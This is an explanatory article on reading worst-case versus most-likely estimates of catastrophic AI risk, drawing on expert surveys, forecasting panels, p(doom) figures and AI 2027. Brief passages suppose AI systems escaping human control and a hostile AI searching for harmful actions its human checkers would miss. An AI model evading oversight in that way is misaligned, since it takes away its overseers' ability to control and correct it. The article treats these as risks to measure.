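# Worst-case and most-likely estimates of catastrophic risk from advanced AI

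## What is the difference between the most likely outcome and the worst plausible one?

Catastrophic risk from advanced AI is the possibility that highly capable AI systems cause, or help people cause, harm on the scale of mass death, enormous economic loss or a lasting loss of human control. Researchers and lawmakers usually focus on AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, and on systems that escape the control of the people who run them. There are no past cases to count, so the published figures rest mostly on the judgment of experts and forecasters.

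Someone estimating catastrophic risk from advanced AI can report the most likely outcome, or the worst plausible outcome and its probability. The two answers can be very different and both be correct.

House fires illustrate the difference. The National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries* estimates that a home fire is reported in the United States every 96 seconds, or roughly 330,000 times a year. The country has well over 100 million homes, so a household's chance of a fire in any one year is below one in 300, and the most likely outcome is no fire. Yet about 88% of American homeowners carry insurance, according to industry figures in PropertyCasualty360's *Strategies for a hassle free home insurance claim* (2024), and their fire and lightning claims averaged $83,991 between 2018 and 2022.

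One chance in 300 of losing $84,000 works out at $280 a year on average, and that is on the generous side. A household that looked only at the most likely outcome would buy no cover. A household that looked only at the average would refuse to pay a cent above it, and insurers have to charge more than the average loss to stay in business. People pay the extra because the rare bad year could ruin them. (Mortgage lenders insist on it for much the same reason.)

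TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives the usual engineering formula for risk as the probability of an undesired event times its consequences, in units such as euros per year. The result is an expected value, the average over all outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The climate scientist Sutton (2018), in *ESD Ideas*, uses the same product to show why the most likely value can mislead. If damage rises steeply with the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, likelihood times damage peaks at a sensitivity well above the most probable one, though exactly where depends on the assumed curves.

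Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought that multiplying probability by damage discarded too much information. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and the certainty of killing one person both come to one expected death, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. They proposed that a risk analyst ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a table in which each row lists a scenario, its probability and its damage. Sorting the rows by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst row backwards gives a curve that shows, for any level of harm, the chance of at least that much. Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as the whole curve, of which the expected value is just one feature.

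### One loss with several true answers

Suppose the damage from a cyberattack follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The distribution is determined by its median and by sigma, the standard deviation of the loss's natural logarithm. If the median is $1 million, half of attacks cost less than that and half cost more. If sigma is 2, about two thirds of attacks cost between $135,000 and $7.4 million.

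| What someone might ask | Statistic | Formula when the median is 1 | Loss, $ million | Chance of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which value is most likely? | Mode | exp(−σ²) | 0.018 | 98% |
| What is typical? | Median | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| What is the average? | Mean (expected value) | exp(σ²/2) | 7.4 | 16% |
| How bad is the worst one in 20? | 95th percentile | exp(1.645σ) | 27 | 5% |
| How bad is the worst one in 100? | 99th percentile | exp(2.326σ) | 105 | 1% |

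A percentile is the value that a given share of outcomes stay below. The 95th percentile of these losses is $27 million, because 95% of them are smaller than that. Four people could truthfully describe this one attack as most likely to cost $18,000 (the mode), typically $1 million (the median), on average $7.4 million (the mean) and, in a bad case, $105 million. The mode, median and mean are equal in a symmetric bell curve, which may be why people use the words loosely, but they differ when the distribution is lopsided.

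The mode is about $18,000, even though the loss has a 98% chance of exceeding that. The probability curve is highest there, so a $1,000 band around the mode is more likely than any other band of the same width, but it still contains little of the total probability. The mode also depends on how the bands are defined, and the peak moves to $1 million if they span equal ratios (a doubling, a tenfold rise) instead of equal widths in dollars.

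About 84% of attacks do less damage than the average, or expected value, because a few very large ones pull it up. The worst 5% of outcomes account for about 64% of the average, and the worst 1% alone account for 37%. An estimate that leaves out these improbable but very harmful outcomes, called the tail of the distribution, therefore misses most of the average.

The loss distribution has no upper limit, so there is no worst loss to report. The 99.9th percentile is $483 million, and higher percentiles keep growing. Naming a worst plausible outcome therefore requires choosing a cut-off, and an honest estimate states it. A tail bound does this, for example "95% confident that the loss is below $27 million".

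How much the cut-off matters depends on how quickly extreme outcomes become rare. In a fat-tailed distribution, they become rare so slowly that they can dominate the average. The log-Cauchy distribution has a fatter tail than the lognormal curve. When it is scaled to have the same median and the same middle half of losses, from $0.26 million to $3.9 million, its 95th percentile is about $5 billion instead of $27 million, and its mean is infinite. Someone who knew only the median and the middle half of the losses could not tell which curve applied, yet the two imply quite different amounts of insurance.

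### What people mean by "worst case"

So far "bad case" has meant the bad end of a range of outcomes. The statement that 1% of attacks will cost over $105 million is a claim about how often large harms occur, and anyone can check it given enough attacks. If 5% of them cost more than that, the 1% figure was too low. Some writers use "worst case" more loosely, for severity alone. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, for instance, applies the term to safety measures that reduce the risk of particularly bad outcomes, without referring to a percentile.

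People also say "worst case" when they are unsure of a probability. An engineer may put a dam's chance of failing this year at one in 10,000, allow that it could be one in 1,000, and call the higher number her worst case. The higher number reflects her uncertainty about the probability, not a bigger flood. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish "frequency", the result of repeated trials, from "probability", a degree of confidence. They define the probability scale using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons, where a probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has of drawing number 632 or lower. The engineer is wrong if her range is narrower than her evidence supports. One year without a failure won't reveal that mistake, and it is even harder to detect for an event that can happen only once.

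A scenario with no probability attached is only a claim that something could happen and would have certain consequences. Kaplan and Garrick called a scenario paired only with its damage a "hazard", and reserved "risk" for cases that also included a probability. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) plotted hazards in this sense, taking 12 scenarios from the literature in which AI systems slip out of human control and placing them by severity and by how hard each would be to stop. They declined to estimate how likely any of them was. Showing that one of its steps cannot occur would refute such a scenario, but showing that it is improbable would not, which makes scenarios hard to argue with and hard to rank.

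A list of scenarios may also omit the disaster that actually happens. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents, said they worried about the accidents its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and suggested adding a last row, "other", and giving it a probability like the rest. Analysts always have at least one piece of evidence for estimating that probability, which is that none of the unlisted accidents has happened yet.

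Computer scientists use "worst case" differently, to describe a guarantee that holds for every possible input, including one chosen by an adversary. *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* gives an example from cryptography. Designers of a secret code assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they know that usually nobody is listening, because a code that stays secure under constant eavesdropping will also be secure when there is less of it.

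A small proportion of dangerous options is also no reassurance if an opponent is searching for them. Suppose a training process could produce many different AI systems, half of them safe. If it is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of disaster is 50%. If something is searching for the dangerous ones, the proportion hardly matters, because the search will find one. A hostile AI might search its options in the same way for a harmful action that its human checkers would miss.

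A guarantee of this kind can fail because of an error in the proof or, more often, because a real attacker violates one of the proof's assumptions, such as that he has no access to the computer itself. Such a guarantee may also be unachievable. One researcher replied to the essay that most worst-case assumptions make the problem of controlling AI impossible to solve, and that he expected nobody could make a language model resist every hostile input with the techniques then available.

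### What counts as a catastrophe

Anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe has to say how much harm counts as one, and people's thresholds differ by many orders of magnitude.

California's Senate Bill 53, the 2025 law on the largest AI models, sets a low threshold for the harm it covers. It concerns any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. A California Assembly committee analysed an earlier draft that set the threshold at more than 100 people. New York also started at 100 and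 later amended its law to more than 50, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

OpenAI's safety framework uses the term "severe harm" for the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) judges the phrase too vague to set a limit on any specific risk. Researchers tend to use higher death tolls. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about harms of more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order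 as examples of catastrophic harm.

Chin defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case. Chin counts existential risks as catastrophic, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "catastrophic" only for disasters that allow eventual recovery, such as the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, or the 1918 influenza. If someone gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance of existential disaster, the total is 10% in Chin's usage, which already includes the 3%, and 13% in the other.

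"Loss of control" is the least clearly defined of these terms. Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition and sorted the cases into three categories: deviation, which people can contain fairly easily; bounded loss of control, which they can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and extends to human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 definition from the International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That definition includes outcomes short of extinction. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Because ordinary chatbots already do this, the probability of loss of control under the bill's wording is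 100%.

On the lognormal curve from before, the same attack has about a 12% chance of causing a loss above $10 million, a 1% chance of one above $100 million, and a 0.03% chance of one above $1 billion.

Saeri and colleagues warn of the same effect in their own survey. Their panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe within five years without further precautions, but they note that small changes in the definitions could move individual risks above or below 10%. Meeting any one of their conditions counts as a catastrophe, so a $100 billion loss with no deaths is enough, and a bad hurricane season can cost the United States that much. They also suspect that the thresholds are not equally severe, since irreversible worldwide authoritarian rule may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The panel's highest figure, for AI systems with dangerous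 capabilities, was 21.5% by 2030. For human extinction from AI, Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants estimated roughly 3% by the end of the century. The forecasters were different people, but their estimate was lower even though it covered seventy more years, as one would expect for a much narrower event.

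## What do published estimates of catastrophic AI risk report?

Most published figures for catastrophic AI risk are probabilities that some disaster will happen, often by a stated date. Some are one person's guess, and others are the median or average of many people's guesses. A few studies asked people to divide their probability among harms of different sizes. Hardly any published figures come with an upper bound and a confidence level for it.

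### Guesses by individuals

Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was publicly agreeing with a resignation post that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon published in September 2026, which accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

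People in the field use p(doom) for their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Scribner (2026) collected several of these estimates in *Here's how AI could kill us all* and pointed out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

| Person | Probability | Of what | Deadline reported |
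|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction | None |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | None |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" | None |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | None |
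| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" | None |

Hubinger and Hinton gave their figures in August and September 2026. The others are older or undated, though the press repeated them that month as if they were made at the same time. Amodei gave his 25% estimate on 17 September 2025, according to Windows Central, and Scribner reports a range of 10–25% for him.

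All of these except Hinton's are point estimates or less precise. Hubinger's "more than 10%" sets only a lower limit, so it is compatible with both 11% and 90%. A tail bound would set an upper limit instead. Hinton gave a range without a confidence level, and he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing AI systems more capable than their supervisors, said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, but gave no probability.

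A 10% estimate can come from an insurer with thousands of past claims or from someone with almost no evidence. Axios notes that people inside an AI lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public interprets it like a one-in-ten chance that a plane will crash.

### The 2022 tournament and the 2023 survey

Researchers have tried to improve on individual estimates by collecting many of them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Over four stages, participants made, debated and revised forecasts, with incentives for accuracy and for arguments that made other people more accurate.

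The median AI specialist gave human extinction from AI a 3% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Saeri and colleagues cite the specialists' figure. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the specialists' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was about 2%. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

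A median can obscure the views of a large minority. If six members of an eleven-person panel estimate the risk at 1% and five estimate it at 50%, the median is 1%. If one of the six switched to 50%, the median would become 50%.

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, they asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

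Half the respondents gave 5% or less, but a minority gave numbers high enough to pull the average up to 14.4%, almost three times the median. A few huge losses pulled up the average for cyberattacks in the same way, but those were possible losses from one attack. These are respondents' opinions about one event, so their average is not a bad-case estimate.

Grace and colleagues also varied the wording. Without the 100-year limit, the median stayed at 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Another group of respondents answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes, so a consistent person could not think it more probable than all the ways combined. The higher median was possible because different people answered the two questions,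 and it suggests that a change of phrasing can be enough to double a median.

### The Delphi study: a distribution over severity

Both projects asked mainly for the probability of crossing a threshold. Saeri and colleagues, at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked how probability was distributed across the full scale of harm.

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, from 37 countries, 214 completed all three. Each expert had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk. The 24 risks ranged from discrimination and fraud to environmental damage and AI systems that pursue goals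 of their own.

For each risk the experts split 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each was to occur between 2025 and 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, democracy and privacy. MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap* gives the instruction for risks that could cause several kinds at once, which was to use the highest level that applied. These are the levels for injury and money:

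| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion and above |

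A $50 billion loss falls between the severe and catastrophic levels. Saeri and colleagues originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after pilot testers objected that some existing harms, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that each year, but they did not raise the top of the severe level to match.

They asked for two sets of answers. "Business as usual" assumed that organisations and governments would keep their current practices and add no new precautions against AI risk. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumed that they would make sensible and cost-effective efforts. The 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe reached it under business as usual. These five had the highest average severity:

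| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval for the panel's average | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
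| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and hacking, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or an AI system acting against human wishes. "Weapons and cyberattacks" overlaps with it but covers only deliberate use by people.

The most likely outcome is the severity level with the most points, which for dangerous capabilities was either "substantial" or "severe". "Catastrophic" (level 5) received 21.5% of the points and contributes 1.08 to the average severity of 3.49, so the other 78.5% must average about 3.1. If "catastrophic" had received the most points, no other level could have received more than 21.5%, and the remaining points would average at most 2.6. Similar arithmetic rules out the two lowest levels.

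The most common answer was that dangerous AI capabilities will probably cause substantial or severe harm by 2030. A summary that reported only this answer would omit the roughly one-in-five chance of something worse. The experts were fairly confident that there would be some harm. Saeri and colleagues interpreted the spread of points across the middle and top of the scale as uncertainty about how large the harm would be, with little doubt that it would occur.

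Average severity is also a poor guide to the chance of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* illustrates the calculation with a hypothetical risk that has a 5% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 2.55. If that 5% moved down to "severe", catastrophe would be impossible, but the average would fall only to 2.50. In the actual results, competition has the same average as dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophe is five percentage points lower. False information has an only slightly lower average, but a much smaller chance of catastrophe.

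This happens because each step up the scale adds one point, while the money at stake rises roughly a hundredfold. If all the harm from dangerous capabilities were financial, a 21.5% chance of losing at least $100 billion would mean an expected loss of at least $21.5 billion. The other 78.5% of outcomes would add at most $7.9 billion, since each would cost no more than $10 billion. Catastrophes would then account for at least 73% of the expected loss.

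#### What the intervals and the 18 risks mean

The 95% intervals describe how precisely the study measured the average opinion of experts like these, so the upper bound of 26.4% for dangerous capabilities is not the highest plausible risk. Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which redraws the panel at random many times from its own members and records how much the average changes. With 10,000 such experts, the intervals would be very narrow even if every expert remained as unsure as before.

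The probabilities of the 18 risks also can't be added together to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, that chance would be 85%. If they all tended to occur together, it could be little higher than the probability of the most likely one. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they expect the catastrophes to be correlated. Peter Slattery, a co-author, told Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

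Mitigation lowered the experts' estimates of average severity by only about half a point or less for every risk, but it lowered their estimates of the chance of catastrophe more sharply. That chance fell by almost half, to 12%, for dangerous capabilities and by eight percentage points, to 9%, for AI systems pursuing their own goals. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (all 12%), inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power (both 11%). All 24 risks remained at 5% or more. The experts had to imagine the "pragmatic mitigations" for themselves, since a fuller description might have steered their answers, so they may have had quite different policies in mind.

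### The forecasting panel of 2026

The newest large set of estimates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly to track how forecasts change. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered questions about catastrophe. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median answers, most of them conditional on how fast AI progresses. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

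| Median expert's probability that AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid. The typical expert attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI, compared with 30% of the total risk if progress is slow.

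These estimates are conditional, so anyone who wants one overall probability has to decide how likely each scenario is. An earlier wave of the panel asked experts to predict how their fellow panellists would answer in 2030. On average, they expected 23% of the panel to say that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. The report at first said that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% probability, but someone can expect 23% of a panel to choose a scenario without giving that scenario a 23% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after a reader objected in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

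The panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Experts gave it 62%, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a 25% chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031.

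That is lower than the Delphi panel's 21.5% for a single risk by 2030, although the Delphi threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher. Part of the gap must come from the Delphi study's wider list of harms, which counts a lasting authoritarian takeover as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks are unusually worried about them. Another part may come from comparing different statistics. Saeri and colleagues published averages and the Forecasting Research Institute published medians, and in the 2023 survey the average was nearly three times the median.

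Some of the 2026 results describe the bad end of a range. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects Americans to report $70 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025, and gives a 25% chance of $93 billion or more. Also assuming rapid progress, the panel's experts gave about a 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, up from two today, and a 5% chance that at least five would be. A planner can use these two forecasts to prepare for a fairly bad outcome and a worse one. For mass death, the panel's published figures give only the chance of exceeding a single threshold.

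### Disagreement between people and one person's uncertainty

Journalists often present p(doom) figures as a range, from nearly zero to 99.99%. The range measures how much LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree. It is not a margin of error, since each seems fairly sure of his own view.

The difference is easiest to see for a quantity such as cybercrime losses. Suppose one forecaster expects $40 billion, give or take 10, and another expects $100 billion, give or take 10, where "give or take" is a standard deviation. A second pair both expect $70 billion, give or take 30. Statisticians split the total spread of such forecasts into two parts:

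total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance between their central estimates

For the first pair that is 100 + 900, and the standard deviation is about $32 billion. For the second pair it is 900 + 0, and the standard deviation is $30 billion. Someone who saw only the combined spread could hardly tell the pairs apart. The first two forecasters ought to compare evidence, because at least one of them is probably badly wrong. The second two already agree, so talking to each other won't help them much.

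*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and disagreement between experts each made up roughly half of the total variation. A survey that collects one probability from each person can measure only the disagreement.

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI can differ very widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about the danger and discussed it together. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The midpoint of about 10% describes neither group's view, and other ways of averaging give quite different answers. It would also be wrong to report "0.12% to 20%" as the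 uncertainty, because no participant said how confident they were that the truth lay in that range. Adding one person with a more extreme view could widen the range without adding any evidence.

The Delphi panel's average severity scores clustered around "substantial". The experts disagreed most about how many points to assign to "catastrophic", especially for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI, and they still disagreed after three rounds of reading each other's reasons. Even if they had agreed, that would not show that their estimates for such events were reliable.

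### AI 2027 and the most likely path

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It describes in detail how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) by the end of 2027. In one ending the AI systems kill almost everyone by about 2030, and in the other the developers slow down and keep control.

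Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. The authors later added a note saying that 2027 was their modal (most likely) year when it was published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when it was published. By November 2025 he was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty.

A forecaster can name 2027 as the most likely year and still think that it probably won't happen by then. Suppose someone gives these invented probabilities for the year in which superintelligence arrives:

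| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 15% | 11% | 8% | 36% |

The mode, or most likely single year for superintelligence to arrive, is 2027. The median is 2029, the first year by which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 30%, so the forecaster would not be very surprised if 2028 began without superintelligence. The forecast has no mean because it includes the possibility that superintelligence never arrives.

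Arrival dates are lopsided for the same reason as cyberattack losses. They cannot fall before the present but can fall far in the future, so the median usually comes after the mode. The bad tail may be the early one, because people would have the least time to prepare. The forecaster above gives 2026 a one-in-ten chance, which is more useful than the mode or the median to somebody planning for a short warning.

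A long scenario is also much less likely than any of its steps. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has an 11% chance of happening. It could still be the most likely complete story if every alternative is even less likely. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote one path in detail because a concrete story is easier to examine and criticise than a set of percentages. They gave no probability for either ending, so a reader who treats the deadly one as their forecast is adding a probability they didn't give.

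## Does an upper bound make sense for a yes-or-no catastrophe?

A cyberattack can cost a thousand dollars or a billion, so a forecaster can give a 95th percentile for the loss. Human extinction either happens or doesn't. If its probability is 10%, the 85th percentile of outcomes is "no extinction" and the 95th is "extinction", and neither adds information beyond the 10%. An upper bound can apply only to the probability, as in "95% confident that the probability of extinction is below 30%".

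Some people think an upper bound on the probability of a yes-or-no catastrophe is pointless, because uncertainty about a probability can be averaged into a single probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. She puts the risk of extinction at 1% if it is easy and 19% if it is hard. Her overall probability is half of 1% plus half of 19%, which is 10%. If she had to make one decision that depended on the risk, she should choose as if she were certain it was 10%.

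A reader made the same argument about an election in the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay by the health economist Alex Bates. Someone who is 40% sure that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, and 60% sure that he has a 45% chance, simply believes that he has a 55% chance.

The spread of probability estimates also doesn't affect an expected-value calculation. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The figure is the same whether the risk falls from 10% to 9.9% or from 50% to 49.9%, and it is also the same if the work has an even chance of cutting the risk by 0.2 percentage points or by nothing.

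Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, used to put the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at 10–90%, because he did not trust himself to be more exact. According to the news site Glavred, he later decided that the honest thing was to take the mean. He now gives about 50%, adding "I'm not claiming precision". Irving's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) explains that several basic debates about AI remain unresolved. Jan Leike of Anthropic accepted the same 10–90% range in 2023, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* from If Anyone Builds It.

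The mean of a range depends on how someone spreads their belief across it. The mean of Irving's range is 50% if he considers every value in it equally likely, but 36% if he gives equal weight to each doubling of the risk.

Irving also said that he did not expect his estimate to fall below 10% or rise above 90% before the outcome was settled. He was predicting how far new evidence could move his estimate, which can't be inferred from the 50% figure alone. Someone about to toss a fair coin would also say 50%, but studying the coin would not change that estimate.

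### When the spread changes the answer

The spread starts to matter when people take the same risk more than once. Another reader of Bates's essay described several ways to build a 10% risk out of urns containing safe and dangerous balls. The table compares two of them with a plain 10%, assuming that the trials are independent within each possible world.

| What the forecaster believes | Risk in one trial | At least one catastrophe in ten trials | Risk in the next trial after one safe trial | After ten safe trials |
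|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is exactly 10% | 10% | 65% | 10% | 10% |
| Even chance that it is 1% or 19% | 10% | 49% | 9.1% | 3.1% |
| 90% chance that it is 0.1%, 10% chance that it is 99.1% | 10% | 11% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

If the risk per trial is known to be 10%, the chance of getting through ten trials is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the chance is the average of 0.99¹⁰ and 0.81¹⁰, or 51%. If catastrophes could repeat, the average number would be the same in both cases, but in the second case most would happen when the risk is 19%, and few when it is 1%. Compounding the average risk of 10% over ten trials would therefore overstate the danger.

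The second forecaster also learns from a safe trial. She gave it a 99% chance in the safer world and an 81% chance in the more dangerous one, so her belief shifts from 50:50 to 55:45 in favor of the safer world, and her estimate of the risk in the next trial falls to 9.1%. The forecaster who is sure the risk is 10% learns nothing from any number of safe trials. But each new AI model is usually more capable than the last, so a safe release is weaker evidence about the next release than a safe draw from an urn is about the next draw. If a trial killed everyone, no one would be left to update their estimate.

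Bates explained the difference with a house. A buyer hears that homes in the area have roughly a 10% chance of catching fire each year. Then a builder tells him that any house wired by an electrician called Smith has a 50% chance and all the others have a 1% chance. For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses. After one year without a fire, the buyer's estimate of his risk drops to 6%. After one year with a fire, it rises to 46%. He should find out who did the wiring, because the owner of a 1% house can mostly relax and the owner of a 50% house should rewire it or sell.

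Learning the true risk is worth paying for only if the answer could change a decision. Imagine a project worth $5 billion that might cause a $100 billion disaster. One forecaster is certain the risk is 10%, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Both would cancel the project, because the expected loss is $10 billion. A study that revealed the true risk would be worth nothing to the certain forecaster. The uncertain one would have a 50% chance of learning that the risk is 1%, and she could then go ahead and gain $4 billion on average. The study is therefore worth up to $2 billion to her. If the project were worth $25 billion, she would go ahead at either risk and should not pay for the study.

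In the last row of the table, one world is almost doomed and the other almost safe, so a precaution that only trims the risk within each world may do little, while one that changes which world people end up in could remove nearly all of the risk. One commenter on the essay gave the example that AI might be safe if only well-funded developers with safety teams could build it, and disastrous if anyone could. What governments should do depends heavily on whether they can influence which of these is true, and the 10% figure doesn't show whether they can. Malcolm Sharpe, a reader of the newsletter AI Snake Oil, pointed out that it is also unclear how p(doom) figures account for human responses. An estimate of the risk from asteroids is lower if it assumes that people would try to deflect one.

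Some safety rules set a risk tolerance and require a specified level of confidence that the true risk is below it. Suppose a rule requires 95% confidence that the probability of catastrophe is under 15%. A forecaster who is sure the probability is 10% passes, but one who thinks 1% and 19% are equally likely fails, because she is only 50% confident that it is under 15%, even though her average estimate is also 10%.

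Such a rule can also produce odd results. If the limit is lowered to 5% and the required confidence stays at 95%, a known risk of 6% fails, but someone who is 96% sure that the risk is 4%, and 4% sure that it is 90%, passes with an average risk of 7.4%. The rule ignores how high the risk could be in the remaining 5% of probability, so it is safest to use it together with the average.

### Two ways to average

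The collapse argument uses the arithmetic mean, which for 1% and 19% is 10%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99 (0.0101), and 19% is odds of 19 to 81 (0.2346). The square root of their product is 0.0487, which converts back to a probability of 4.6%, less than half the headline estimate of 10%.

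A simple count supports using the arithmetic mean when we are uncertain which world we live in. If 100 planets each have a 1% risk and another 100 each have a 19% risk, then on average 1 planet in the first group and 19 in the second will suffer the catastrophe, which is 20 out of 200, or 10%. An insurer that based its premiums on the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 4.6%, would collect less than half of its expected losses.

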